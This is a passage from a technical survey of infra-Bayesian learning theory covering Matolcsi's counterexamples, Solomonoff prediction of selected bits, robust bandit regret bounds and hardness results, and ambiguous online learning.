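An agent with a larger class can still fail in worlds outside it. Suppose the class contains every world with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. This class is learnable and includes the alternating world, so a policy that learns it can no longer fail there. But it can still fail on a sequence that has a 1 at every square-free position (one whose number is not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. Every finite-state hypothesis assigns a tiny probability to a long stretch of this sequence, yet a simple program can print it. The danger comes from sequences like this, which lie outside the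 agent's class but are regular enough to turn up in the real world.

Matolcsi admits that the flaw is contrived and a real training process may have no reason to produce it. But he was looking for provable guarantees, and low regret on the class does not rule out the flaw.

### False promises in Morse code

Requiring the policy to be Bayes-optimal as well as to have low regret ensures that the agent never plays Y, provided that the agent is certain its actions don't affect what it observes and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence positive probability. Under these conditions, replacing Y with X lowers the expected loss after any history.

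The protection disappears when the agent also considers worlds in which its actions affect its observations. In Matolcsi's next example, playing Y still adds 1 to the agent's loss, and each observation of a 1 adds 10. The agent's actions have no effect on the observations. After some experimenting, it notices that the observations spell out a promise in Morse code of 1,000 turns of 0s if it plays Y until turn 1,000. It does so, but the promised 0s do not come. The observations then spell out an apology and a promise of 10,000 turns of 0s if it plays Y until turn 10,000.

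Whether the agent falls for this again depends on its prior. Suppose the prior favours hypotheses in which such promises are kept, and almost no other hypothesis predicts Morse code. At turn t, the agent then thinks it at least 50% likely that losing 1 now will save it 10 around turn 10t. It accepts while 5γ⁹ᵗ > 1, which holds until about turn 0.18/(1 − γ). An agent with γ = 0.9999 has an effective lifespan of 10,000 turns and keeps playing Y for about the first 1,800. This share does not shrink as the agent becomes more patient, so the regret does not go to zero.

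None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap, because every consequence they predict ends after a finite number of turns. The hypothesis class is learnable, and the agent fails only because the true world is outside it.

### Can Solomonoff induction learn the even bits?

The Morse code example needs an unusual prior, so Matolcsi asked whether Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs, has the same weakness. He considered only prediction, with no actions, on a sequence whose even-numbered bits are all 0 and whose odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and possibly uncomputable. The odd-numbered bits might encode a claim that some later even-numbered bit will be 1, followed by a new claim each time the last one proves false. The question is whether the predictor would keep giving these claims credence.

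Solomonoff's theorem covers only sequences drawn from a computable distribution. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) had already proved that if a program correctly predicts certain bits of a sequence and abstains on the rest, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct value of those bits goes to 1, whatever the other bits are. The result was motivated by tasks such as recognising handwritten characters, where the labels follow a simple rule but nobody has a simple model of the images.

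The proof compares all the programs that have reproduced the sequence so far with those among them that are about to break the rule. Since the rule is computable, one can cut off each rule-breaking program's output at its first violation, which makes their total weight comparable to that of the programs that print one particular finite string and stop. As the sequence grows, that weight becomes negligible next to the weight of the full group.

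The theorem requires dividing the predictor's raw probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum, which is less than 1 because some programs stop or run for ever without printing another bit. Lattimore and colleagues found a sequence in which every even bit copies the bit before it, yet the raw probability of the correct even bit does not go to 1. They found this surprising because the correction had made no difference to other results in the field.

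The proof also relied on a result that its discoverers had shared only privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version, so they proved convergence in another way and measured its speed. If the error at each selected bit is the probability given to the wrong value, the sum of the squared errors stays below a bound that grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule. For some rules, the plain sum of the errors has no such bound, though it grows very slowly. This rules out a bound proportional to the rule's complexity, which Lattimore and colleagues had thought possible. For classification tasks where the classifier's running time is limited, the bound on the sum of squares is only polynomial in the program's length.

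The 2011 theorem covers rules that determine a bit exactly. If each even bit is instead 0 with probability 80%, independently of everything else, nobody knows whether the prediction converges to 80%. Lattimore and colleagues listed the general question as open, and Matolcsi guessed that the answer is yes but would be hard to prove.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved it for a different predictor, whose hypotheses can all consult the same reflective oracle, the imaginary device from the work on the grain of truth problem. The theorem even covers rules that give only a range for the probability that the next bit is 1, which makes each rule a credal set. Let d be the distance from the prediction to the range at each step, and K the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the ends of the range. If the true distribution respects the range, then

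2 × the expected sum of d² ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. For a rule that takes 100 bits to write down, the predictor should miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times, plus a fixed number.

In the proof, Kusum compares the predictor with a second one that copies the first's forecast when it is inside the range and otherwise moves it to the nearest end. With the oracle, the second predictor is one of the first's hypotheses, and a Bayesian mixture never does much worse than any hypothesis it contains. The argument does not work for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor, for which the question is still open.

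These results weaken the motivating example of a string in which every second bit is 0. A single Bayesian mixture can learn that rule even if none of its hypotheses describes the whole string correctly. But the predictors are uncomputable and don't choose actions. Matolcsi was unsure whether an agent built on Solomonoff's prior would learn to avoid Y, because the prospect of large future rewards might still mislead it.

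### Regret against a partial hypothesis

For an infra-Bayesian agent, the even-bits rule can simply be one of the hypotheses. Write V(π, H) for the worst-case value of policy π over all the environments that a partial hypothesis H allows. Let π\* now be the policy with the highest worst-case value under H. The *infra-Bayesian regret* is

Regret(π, H) = V(π\*, H) − V(π, H).

Both terms are worst cases, as if chosen by an adversary who knows the agent's whole policy and may do anything that H permits. Matolcsi calls this adversary Murphy. Learnability is defined as before, but with this regret in place of the classical one. If H is true of the world, an agent with low regret earns nearly V(π\*, H) or more, even if H leaves most of the world undescribed.

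Kosoy proved that an agent can learn a broad class of partial hypotheses, those with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does. The even-bits rule needs only two states. Suppose an agent that learns this class earns 1 for each even bit it predicts correctly and nothing for odd bits. In the long run it will get almost all the even bits right, whatever the odd bits are. The 80% rule is no harder to learn, and guarantees close to 0.8 per even bit. But the agent can learn only the rules in its class, whereas Solomonoff induction learns every computable rule that fixes a bit exactly.

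The definition's weakness is that its benchmark may be low. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is that one lever pays 0.6 a round and another pays between 0.5 and 0.9. In reality, the second lever always pays 0.9. The first lever has the higher worst-case value, so an agent that always pulls it has zero infra-Bayesian regret, although it earns 0.3 a round less than an agent that knew the true payoffs.

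Appel's remedy of adding a more specific hypothesis also helps here. The second lever does in fact give a reward of at least 0.85, and if the class includes the hypothesis that it does, low regret on every hypothesis requires the agent to get nearly 0.85. The guarantee is therefore as good as the highest minimum reward that any true hypothesis in the class provides, so its strength depends heavily on how large a class the agent can learn.

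### Old flaws under the new definition

Matolcsi then tested the earlier flaws against this definition. He returned to the policy that plays Y while the observations alternate, again with a loss of 1 for playing Y and 10 for each observation of a 1. Suppose each hypothesis gives a range for the probability of a 1, the same for both actions. If the top of the range is well below 1, the adversary cannot keep the alternation going for long. If it is close to 1, the adversary can, but has no reason to. Alternating gives the agent an average loss of 6 a turn, 5 from the observations and 1 from playing Y, while showing a 1 as often as it can gives the agent a loss of almost 10. The flaw therefore hardly affects the worst case, and the policy has low regret under every hypothesis, even though it still plays Y forever if the observations keep alternating.

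Infra-Bayesianism improves on the classical theory for the square-free sequence. No finite-state hypothesis describes the sequence fully, but a partial one can require every fourth and every ninth bit to be 0 and leave the rest open. Under this hypothesis, two thirds of the bits can be 1, so the adversary can impose a loss of about 6.67 a turn by showing as many 1s as possible. About 60.8% of the bits in the square-free sequence are 1, so an agent that responds to it by always playing Y loses about 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 a turn. The adversary would then prefer to show the square-free sequence, and the agent's regret would be about 0.41. An agent with low regret under this hypothesis therefore cannot have the flaw of always playing Y on that sequence.

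The agent can still have a milder flaw. If it plays Y on only half the turns, its loss on the square-free sequence is 6.58, which is less than 6.67, so the flaw adds nothing to its regret. In general, an agent's avoidable loss can be as large as the difference between the loss its best true hypothesis guarantees and the loss it could achieve in the actual world. Adding the rule that every 25th bit is 0 lowers the adversary's best alternative to 6.4, which leaves less room for avoidable loss.

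The Morse code also remains a problem. With a suitable prior, an agent may reason that an adversary free to choose the bits would show 1s, and that an adversary that spells out promises must therefore be bound to keep them. Matolcsi thought a simplicity prior over partial hypotheses might prevent this, but so might a simplicity prior in the classical theory.

In Matolcsi's best-known example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and it expects the worst of everything it has no model for. Then the rain stops, and it finds a coin in its pocket. These pleasant surprises outweigh a burn, so the agent could touch the stove and still do better than its hypotheses guarantee, and the regret bound no longer rules this out. Matolcsi called the story somewhat unfair, since the problem shrinks if some hypothesis accounts for most of the good luck.

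One proposed remedy is a family of hypotheses, one for each value of c, in which the stove burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most c per turn. Choosing the period for the average is difficult. A rule such as "at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns" fails in a world where runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer. Averaging over the agent's whole life would make the hypothesis depend on γ, but the definition of learnability requires hypotheses to stay fixed while γ changes.

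For example, suppose the stove burns the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. The agent can test this only by being burned for about half its life, however patient it is. If the number of burns were fixed at 10,000, a patient enough agent could test it in a small fraction of its life.

Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees anyone could then prove for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", but that the theory plausibly brings the question closer to an answer. An agent needs hypotheses detailed enough to account for most of its good fortune, yet simple enough to fit in its memory. He doubted that theoretical work could do much to identify which classes of hypotheses meet both conditions in the real world.

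### Kosoy's replies and the search for a finer criterion

Kosoy first objected to the stove example. She argued that an agent touches the stove to test hypotheses in which touching it is sometimes good, and that no agent can learn without exploring. People who played with chemicals, she said, may once have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring and had already been burned many times. He found it strange that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee that the agent would leave the stove alone.

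Kosoy granted that the regret bound does not rule this out, but argued that a natural algorithm with such a bound would occasionally pick a hypothesis that still looked plausible and follow the best policy for it. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended doing so. This is a good reason to expect sensible behaviour from that algorithm, but the regret bound does not produce that behaviour.

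Kosoy then looked for a stricter criterion. Suppose that each turn brings a good signal, with a loss of 0, or a bad one, with a loss of 1, and that the agent chooses between an action that adds no loss and one that adds 0.1. If the agent knows nothing about the world, the worst case is a bad signal every turn. Taking the second action only after a good signal is as good as never taking it, because in the worst case no good signal ever comes. But if a little noise sometimes produces good signals, taking the second action after them adds loss without any benefit. She called a policy *robustly optimal* if it is the limit of the best policies as such noise shrinks to zero, and proposed that a learner should converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis.

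Kosoy soon withdrew the proposal, because several partial hypotheses can be true at once and may have no optimal policy in common. A weaker criterion would accept any policy that is robustly optimal for some more specific version of a true hypothesis. But in one such version, paying brings about good signals, and the wasteful policy may then be robustly optimal. One could assume that the agent's actions don't affect the signals, but Kosoy suspected that a consistent criterion would then need random choices hidden from the adversary. Allowing those would undo, or at least complicate, the theory's treatment of Newcomb's problem.

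She tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may have to touch the stove now and then. With enough hypotheses, there is always one under which touching it might help, and an agent with a perfect model of its world would never be pleasantly surprised. This may well be right, but it does not limit how often the agent gets burned.

Vinayak Pathak, a reader who has published on learning theory, later suggested keeping classical regret and making the credal set a set of priors over ordinary environments. The agent would try to keep its expected classical regret small under the worst of those priors. This measure is ordinary Bayesian regret if the set contains a single prior, and the worst regret in any environment if it contains all possible priors. It would count the missing 0.3 in the lever example. Kosoy replied that it would not help with worlds outside the class, and Pathak agreed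 that he had lost sight of the original goal.

Enlarging the class would not help. If it contained every possible sequence of odd bits, and the agent were also rewarded for predicting them, the benchmark would be someone who knew all the odd bits in advance, and no learner could come close to that. Infra-Bayesian regret has to use a low benchmark to give the agent a target it can reach in a world it cannot fully describe.

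Kosoy has also mentioned a generalisation in which the agent has a credal set of priors over partial hypotheses. Average regret under one prior and worst-case regret over the class are both special cases. The generalisation changes how the agent weighs its hypotheses, but each hypothesis still has the same low benchmark.

Kosoy told Matolcsi that it is natural to assume that some prior over hypotheses is both rich and tractable. In her view, Solomonoff's prior with a limit on computation almost qualifies, and the success of deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many domains. She has since described one way to construct such a prior, which is to start with an intractable simplicity prior and replace each hypothesis with a partial one that is easier to compute and still true whenever the original is. This leaves open how much detail each replacement can lose before its guarantee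 becomes too low to be useful.

Part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* works this out for Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. An agent can merge many states into a few, use credal sets for the details it has dropped, and still have a performance guarantee in the full environment. The series also covers known regret bounds for these coarser models. This partly answers Matolcsi's question for one type of world, by showing how a small model can support a guarantee about a larger one. There are now published regret bounds for the simpler case of robust bandits, for which he could cite only an unpublished paper of Kosoy's, but the hot stove problem still has no agreed solution.

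## Robust bandits: from a regret bound to the edge of what can be computed

The bounds that Matolcsi lacked began to appear a year later for bandits, which are problems without memory. In her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied bandits in which a hypothesis gives only a credal set of outcome distributions for each option, or arm. She and Appel later renamed them *robust bandits*.

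### The game and its benchmark

Before play starts, an adversary picks one hypothesis, h\*, from the class and must keep to it for all T rounds. The learner knows the class, the arms, the possible outcomes, the reward for each pair of arm and outcome, and T, but not h\*. Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary sees the choice and picks a distribution from the credal set h\*(x).
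3. Chance draws an outcome from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward for that arm and outcome.

The adversary may pick a different distribution every time and may react to everything that has happened so far. Write v(x) for the worst-case value of arm x under h\*, and V\* for the highest v(x) of any arm. Then

Regret(T) = T × V\* − the learner's expected total reward.

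Regret is measured against someone who knows h\* but not what the adversary will do. This is infra-Bayesian regret with a fixed number of rounds, T, in place of a discount factor. The learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

Kosoy's main example is a city that resets its traffic lights every day. Two roads leave a residential neighbourhood, one for the beach and one for the cinema, and a third road crosses both. An arm is a choice of red and green times at the two crossings, and the reward is minus the total time drivers wait. Residents make a constant number of leisure trips on average, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. A hypothesis therefore consists of two numbers, the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third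 road. The city can learn both, while the adversary controls the split.

Neither classical kind of bandit fits this example. In a *stochastic* bandit, each arm has a fixed average reward, but here the split changes from day to day. In an *adversarial* bandit, the rewards may change arbitrarily between rounds, and the learner competes with the best single arm in hindsight. With infinitely many arms, however, the learner can do this only if the reward depends on the arm in some regular way within each round. That condition may fail here, because drivers may abruptly change roads once a red light passes a certain length.

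Competing with the best choice in hindsight is a form of *agnostic learning*, the usual response to nonrealizable problems. An agnostic learner assumes nothing about the environment and tries to do about as well as the best policy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe how often this goal is impractical. (Pathak, who had proposed a different measure of regret, now works at CORAL.) Some natural classification problems are computationally easy in the realizable case but intractable in the agnostic one. In bandits, agnostic regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class, so a class of a million policies multiplies it by 1,000. In reinforcement learning, agnostic learners usually need far too much data.

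Robust bandits avoid these results because their guarantee is weaker. An agnostic guarantee holds in every environment, but a robust one holds only if at least one hypothesis in the class is true. One can always meet this condition by adding the hypothesis that anything may happen, but its worst-case value is so low that a guarantee of reaching it is worthless. The robust approach is therefore useful only if people can write down hypotheses that are both true and informative. That seems plausible for traffic, where they can specify what is stable and leave the rest open.

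### The square-root bound of 2024

If there are infinitely many arms, the learner can't try them all, so the hypotheses need some structure. In Kosoy's *linear* setting, a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.7". The equations may differ from arm to arm, and a limited number of unknown parameters determines them.

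Her algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data. It picks the hypothesis with the highest worst-case value and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly, until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially. Then it picks again. Learning theorists call this principle *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. If the average outcome is at least as good as the chosen hypothesis predicts, the learner earns about V\* or more. Otherwise it gains evidence against some of its hypotheses, which can happen only a limited number of times before few are left.

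Leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that barely grows with T, Kosoy's bound on the regret is

R × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T / S.

Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of independent equations. S lies between 0 and 1 and measures the angle at which the equations cut the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. A small S means they nearly graze it. R is related to the condition number used in numerical analysis, which measures how much a calculation can magnify small errors. The range of the rewards appears only in the omitted term. Kosoy also proved that any bound of this type must depend on Z, S and R. In one family of examples where R grows as T^(3/2), every learner's regret is proportional to T. For classes in which competing hypotheses always predict clearly different outcomes, she proved a much better bound that grows only with the logarithm of T.

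The restriction to equations matters because hypotheses of the form "at least this much" can be far harder to learn. In one of her examples, the hypotheses come arbitrarily close to inequalities of this kind, and every learner's regret grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the arms. For D = 21 the exponent is 0.9, so regret over a million rounds could be on the order of 250,000. Appel's remedy for a low benchmark was to add such hypotheses, for instance that a lever yields at least 0.85. This causes no trouble with a few levers, since the learner can use an ordinary algorithm for adversarial bandits, but with a continuum of arms regret may grow too fast for the remedy to be practical.

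### Which classes a learner can learn

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, dropped the linear structure and asked what makes any class of partial hypotheses learnable. They adapted the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. In each round, the learner has an estimate of what every arm does and chooses the probability of playing each one. Some hypotheses predict almost the same observations as the estimate under those probabilities, so the round does little to distinguish them from it. A number ε sets how close the predictions must be for a hypothesis to count. The coefficient is the most the learner can lose if one of these hypotheses is true, given that it chose the probabilities to make that maximum as small as possible.

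Partial hypotheses make "lookalike" a one-way relation. Suppose the learner estimates a 0.4 probability of rain, and a hypothesis allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.5. The distance from the estimate to the hypothesis is zero, because the hypothesis allows 0.4. The distance from the hypothesis to the estimate is greater than zero, because the hypothesis also allows other probabilities, such as 0.5. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure how far the estimate lies outside the hypothesis. They also soften the cutoff, so that hypotheses slightly too far away still count in part.

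If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε^p and the estimates are good enough, the regret is at most about T^(1−p/2), which is √T for p = 1 and T^(3/4) for p = 1/2. The lower bound is looser. For p = 1/2 it shows only that every learner has regret of at least about √T, and for p = 1 it gives no useful bound. Together, the two results still determine which classes allow regret below T^c for some fixed c < 1, as long as good estimates are available. This is a general answer, for games without memory, to the question Appel had called a big unstudied problem.

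The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds disagree with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can profit forever. This limits how long the odds can contradict a true hypothesis. For 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the accumulated error is at most about 12, however long the game lasts.

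However, a prediction can agree with a true hypothesis and still mislead the learner. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, but it may keep the learner on the wrong arm. To fix this, Appel and Kosoy add another bettor, a pessimist who profits whenever the market expects too much reward.

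For robust linear bandits, the new theory replaces Z² with Z in the bound, which for a ten-dimensional class makes it ten times smaller. It also covers a form of reinforcement learning in which the learner plays many short episodes. Within an episode the world has a state, and the learner's actions together with the adversary's choices determine the next state. Each episode then counts as a single round, with a whole policy as the arm and the complete record of the episode as the outcome. For k states, a actions and T episodes of H steps each, the regret is at most about

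H × √(k³ × a × T).

The best earlier bound, from research on learning against other agents, grew as T^(2/3). The new bound grows more slowly, but with rewards on the same scale and constants ignored, it is smaller only once T exceeds k⁷ × a. For ten states and five actions, that is 50 million episodes.

The benefit of this choice of benchmark is also clearest in this setting. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of such problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Regret against the worst-case value avoids this exponential growth. However, their algorithm has to solve a minimisation involving every remaining hypothesis in each round, and they did not show how to do this in a reasonable time.

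### Chords of a disc

Kosoy and Pathak took up the question of computing time. They narrowed the linear setting until they found a case in which a fast learner exists. The arms form a solid ball, as do the outcomes, in any number of dimensions. The reward is linear, and a hypothesis is a set of equations

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

where x is the arm, y is the average outcome, and the learner doesn't know the matrices B and C or the vector d.

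For example, suppose an arm is a number x between −1 and 1, and an outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1. Suppose also that h\* fixes the average of the first coordinate at x/2 and leaves the second open, and that the reward is the second coordinate. For each arm, the possible averages form a vertical chord of the disc, and the worst of them is the chord's lower end. At x = 0 the chord passes through the centre, so the worst-case value is −1. At x = 1 the chord is shorter and the worst-case value is about −0.87, which is V\*. The learner has to discover how the chord depends on the arm, but does not have to predict where on the chord the average will fall.

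The equations must also stay a minimum distance from merely touching the ball, and S again measures how well they meet this requirement. Near the edge, small errors have large effects. Moving a line from a distance of 1 to 0.999 from the disc's centre lengthens the chord from 0 to about 0.09, so a learner that is off by a thousandth may badly misjudge the worst case.

### An ellipsoid that grows

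Kosoy and Pathak give a simple warm-up algorithm that combines the arm and the average outcome into one vector, (1, x, y). The equations confine all true averages to a single flat subspace, so learning h\* amounts to learning this subspace. The learner may never find all of it, since the adversary may leave some directions unused, but unused directions add no regret.

If there were no noise, every new average would reveal a direction of the subspace exactly. Because there is noise, the learner instead keeps an ellipsoid of vectors that it considers possible. The ellipsoid starts as a tiny ball and stretches as evidence comes in. (The 2024 algorithm works the other way round, with a large set of hypotheses that shrinks.)

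The algorithm divides the T rounds into blocks of n and plays one arm throughout each block. When choosing the arm, it treats an average outcome as possible only if the combined vector lies in the ellipsoid. If some arm has no possible outcome, the algorithm plays it, since any outcome there will be informative. Otherwise it plays the arm with the best worst case. This choice is optimistic, because a small ellipsoid contains few of the adversary's options and so makes the arms look better than they are. At the end of the block, the algorithm averages the n outcomes. If the combined vector for that average lies outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid towards it. Otherwise it leaves the ellipsoid unchanged.

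The bound on the regret comes from counting two sorts of block. If the ellipsoid did not change, the average outcome was one the learner had considered possible, so the reward was at least the worst case it had expected. That expectation can fall short of V\* only by the noise in an average of n outcomes, about 1/√n. Over all T rounds, these blocks cost at most about T/√n. A block that does change the ellipsoid may go as badly as possible and cost about n. But each change increases the volume of the ellipsoid by at least 40%, and its size has a limit, so the number of changes grows only with the logarithm of n. Without the logarithm, the total is about

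n + T/√n.

For T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, n = 10,000 gives 100 blocks and makes each term 10,000, so the bound is 20,000, or 0.02 per round. With blocks of 100 rounds, the averages are too noisy and the bound rises to 100,100. With blocks of 250,000 rounds, each mistake adds too much regret and the bound rises to 252,000. The best n is about T^(2/3), which is 10,000 here, so the regret of this algorithm grows as T^(2/3). A √T bound would be 1,000 for the same T.

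The warm-up is slow because it finishes every block, even if the first few outcomes already show that the learner was wrong about the arm. The improved algorithm has no hard boundary. It considers every outcome possible but adds a penalty λp to the reward, where p is the squared distance of the combined vector from the origin, measured in units of the ellipsoid. The learner picks the arm for which the smallest sum of reward and penalty is highest. The same penalty then gives a running limit on the loss. After n rounds of a block, the loss is at most about

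λ × n × p + n/λ,

with p calculated for the average outcome so far. The learner ends the block and updates the ellipsoid as soon as n × p reaches 1. Each block then costs about λ, however long it lasts, plus 1/λ for every round. Since the number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of T, setting λ = √T makes the total about √T.

Kosoy and Pathak say that they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves, and that the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved the bound to √T when they gave it their accumulated notes. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the setting includes an ordinary kind of bandit for which that limit was already known.

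### Where fast computation ends

By the main theorem, this learner has regret of about √T for every hypothesis in the class, and its computing time is polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description. The factor multiplying √T is polynomial in the dimensions, 1/S and the range of the rewards. Kosoy and Pathak count a learner as efficient only if its regret is bounded by a fixed power of T with an exponent below 1. A weaker definition would be trivial, since a learner could postpone an exponentially long calculation until enough rounds had passed for its running time to count as polynomial in T.

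The difficult step is choosing the arm, because it requires maximising over arms a quantity that is a minimum over outcomes. Convex duality, a standard technique, turns the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation of a quadratic function under quadratic constraints. Such problems are hard in general, but Daniel Bienstock published an algorithm in 2016 that solves them quickly to any desired accuracy if the number of constraints stays fixed. This problem has six constraints in any dimension, because one quadratic inequality can describe a ball.

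Shapes with corners can need many more constraints, and this is where the hardness results begin. Kosoy and Pathak proved that efficient learning becomes NP-hard after any one of these changes:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball.
- The arms form a polytope described by inequalities, such as a cube, instead of a ball.
- Both remain balls, but the coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm.

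On the cube, finding the best arm can be as hard as dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, a well-known NP-hard problem. Each point is given one coordinate of the cube, so every corner assigns +1 or −1 to each point and divides the points into two groups. Kosoy and Pathak constructed a hypothesis under which a corner's worst-case value rises with the number of links between the groups. Finding the best arm is then hard even for someone who already knows h\*. Learning can't be easier, because someone who knows h\* could run a fast learner against a simulated adversary and then pick at random one of the arms it played. If the learner's regret was low, that arm is probably close to the best.

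Learning can also be hard when the best arm is easy to compute from the hypothesis. In the last example, the hidden hypothesis is a group of k points, and the best arm is that same group. But the adversary can show the learner the same network in every round, giving answers consistent with every group of k points that are all linked to one another. A learner with low regret would have to find such a group, which is another NP-hard problem.

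Kosoy and Pathak conclude that their special case lies at the boundary of what is tractable, which is true in the directions they tried. Arms in a simplex cause no difficulty, because the learner needs to consider only its few corners. A quite different class could also be tractable, and they list finding one as an open problem.

The simplex result is the most awkward for the larger programme. If an outcome is one of a finite list of events, its average is a list of probabilities, and such lists form a simplex. In one of Kosoy's examples from 2024, a doctor adjusts a patient's doses every month, and the outcome is which of three symptoms appear, one of which follows no known rule. There are only eight combinations of symptoms, so a computer could probably manage despite the NP-hardness, which concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem. For an agent whose observations can take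 thousands of values, the theorem offers no efficient method.

### Predicting a set of labels

Partial hypotheses also make sense for plain prediction, without arms or rewards. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), which appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, studies a learner that sees an item and predicts a set of labels. The item might be the beginning of a Python file, and the labels might be the characters that can legally come next. A hypothesis assigns a set of allowed labels to every item, without giving them probabilities. A prediction is correct if it includes the label that actually appears and none that the true hypothesis forbids. Leaving out the actual label is an *overconfidence* mistake, and including a forbidden one is an *underconfidence* mistake.

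The learner notices overconfidence at once but may never notice underconfidence, because the forbidden labels don't appear. Suppose that one unknown item always has the label 1, while every other item can have 0 or 1. A cautious learner predicts both labels for an item until it has seen that item 1,000 times without a 0, and from then on predicts only 1. It makes 1,000 underconfidence mistakes on the special item. On any other item, it can make one overconfidence mistake, but only after 1,000 rounds with that item. It therefore makes at most about 2,000 mistakes in a million rounds.

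An adversary can force nearly half that number. It takes 1,000 items and shows each one up to 1,000 times with the label 1. Whenever the learner drops 0 from its prediction, the adversary answers 0 and moves on to the next item. If the learner never drops 0 for some item, the adversary can declare that item the special one, which makes all 1,000 predictions for it mistakes. Otherwise the learner makes a mistake on each of the other 999 items.

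This class is an example in which the best learner's number of mistakes grows as √T. Kosoy proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the only other possibilities are that the number stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T. Classical online prediction has only those two cases. It also allows fewer mistakes when the class is small. With 1,000 hypotheses, a classical learner never needs to make more than 9 mistakes, whereas the 1,000 hypotheses in the example can force 999.

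The same three rates were already known from *apple tasting*, a prediction problem in which the learner gets feedback only on the items it accepts. Kosoy showed how to translate any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same number of mistakes, which explains the match. The classification assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true and covers only finite sets of labels.

### Open questions, and worlds with memory

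Kosoy's thesis ended with a list of open questions. The later papers on bandits settled some of them.

| Question in 2024 | Answer by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a learner with low regret compute its choices efficiently? | Yes for balls and linear equations, but NP-hard for several small generalisations (Kosoy and Pathak) |
| Can the bound grow with the dimension Z instead of Z²? | Yes (Appel and Kosoy) |
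| Are there bounds for classes without a linear structure? | Yes, through the decision-estimation coefficient (Appel and Kosoy) |
| Does the theory extend to reinforcement learning? | Yes for short episodes with few states, without an efficient algorithm (Appel and Kosoy) |
| Is the regret low with high probability, and not only on average? | Yes in the special case with balls (Kosoy and Pathak) |
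| Can the learner do without knowing T in advance? | Yes, by restarting with ever longer horizons, a standard technique (Appel and Kosoy) |
| Must the regret depend on the number of equations W? | Not settled, and the 2025 bound still grows with √W (Appel and Kosoy) |
| What are the lower bounds when hypotheses are clearly distinct? | Not addressed |

There has been less progress on the broader questions from 2023. In a status report, Kosoy asked for agents that run in a reasonable time, favour simple hypotheses and come with a guarantee in each environment. There is now an agent with a guarantee and a reasonable running time for one class of bandits, but nothing in that class corresponds to Occam's razor. Matolcsi asked which classes are detailed enough to give a useful benchmark and small enough to handle. The hardness results give a partial, negative answer, since they show that small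 additions can make a tractable class intractable.

The larger gap is that robust bandits have no memory. The same credal sets are available in every round, so there are no traps, meaning actions that do lasting damage. In Appel and Kosoy's episodes, actions can have consequences, but only until the next reset. Even this small amount of memory makes the problem much larger. Each policy that doesn't randomise is an arm, and with ten states, five actions and ten steps there are 5¹⁰⁰ of them.

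In 2025, it was an open question whether any algorithm for these episodes achieves regret of about √T in polynomial time. One exists for when the learner can see what its opponent did, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural here, because their adversary stands for whatever the learner cannot model. Kosoy and Pathak hope that their own techniques will carry over. Kosoy's earlier theorem about hypotheses with finitely many hidden states shows that learning is possible in worlds that never reset, but it does not give an efficient method.

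## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: from a theory of agents to a proposed alignment method

In a robust bandit, as in AIXI, the reward depends only on the learner's actions and observations. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is the part of the agenda that tries to let an agent care about things it never observes. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) sets out the theory and proves its basic properties. The agenda's one concrete proposal for aligning an AI, Physicalist Superimitation, depends on this theory but is still an informal sketch.

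### A towel over the camera

AIXI's hypotheses are about its own observations, such as the pixels from a camera, while physical theories are about particles or fields. To predict its observations from a physical theory, an agent has to add *bridge rules*, which specify where in the universe the agent is and how the state of the universe determines what it observes. These rules are probably longer than the laws of physics, so a prior that favours short descriptions penalises them heavily.

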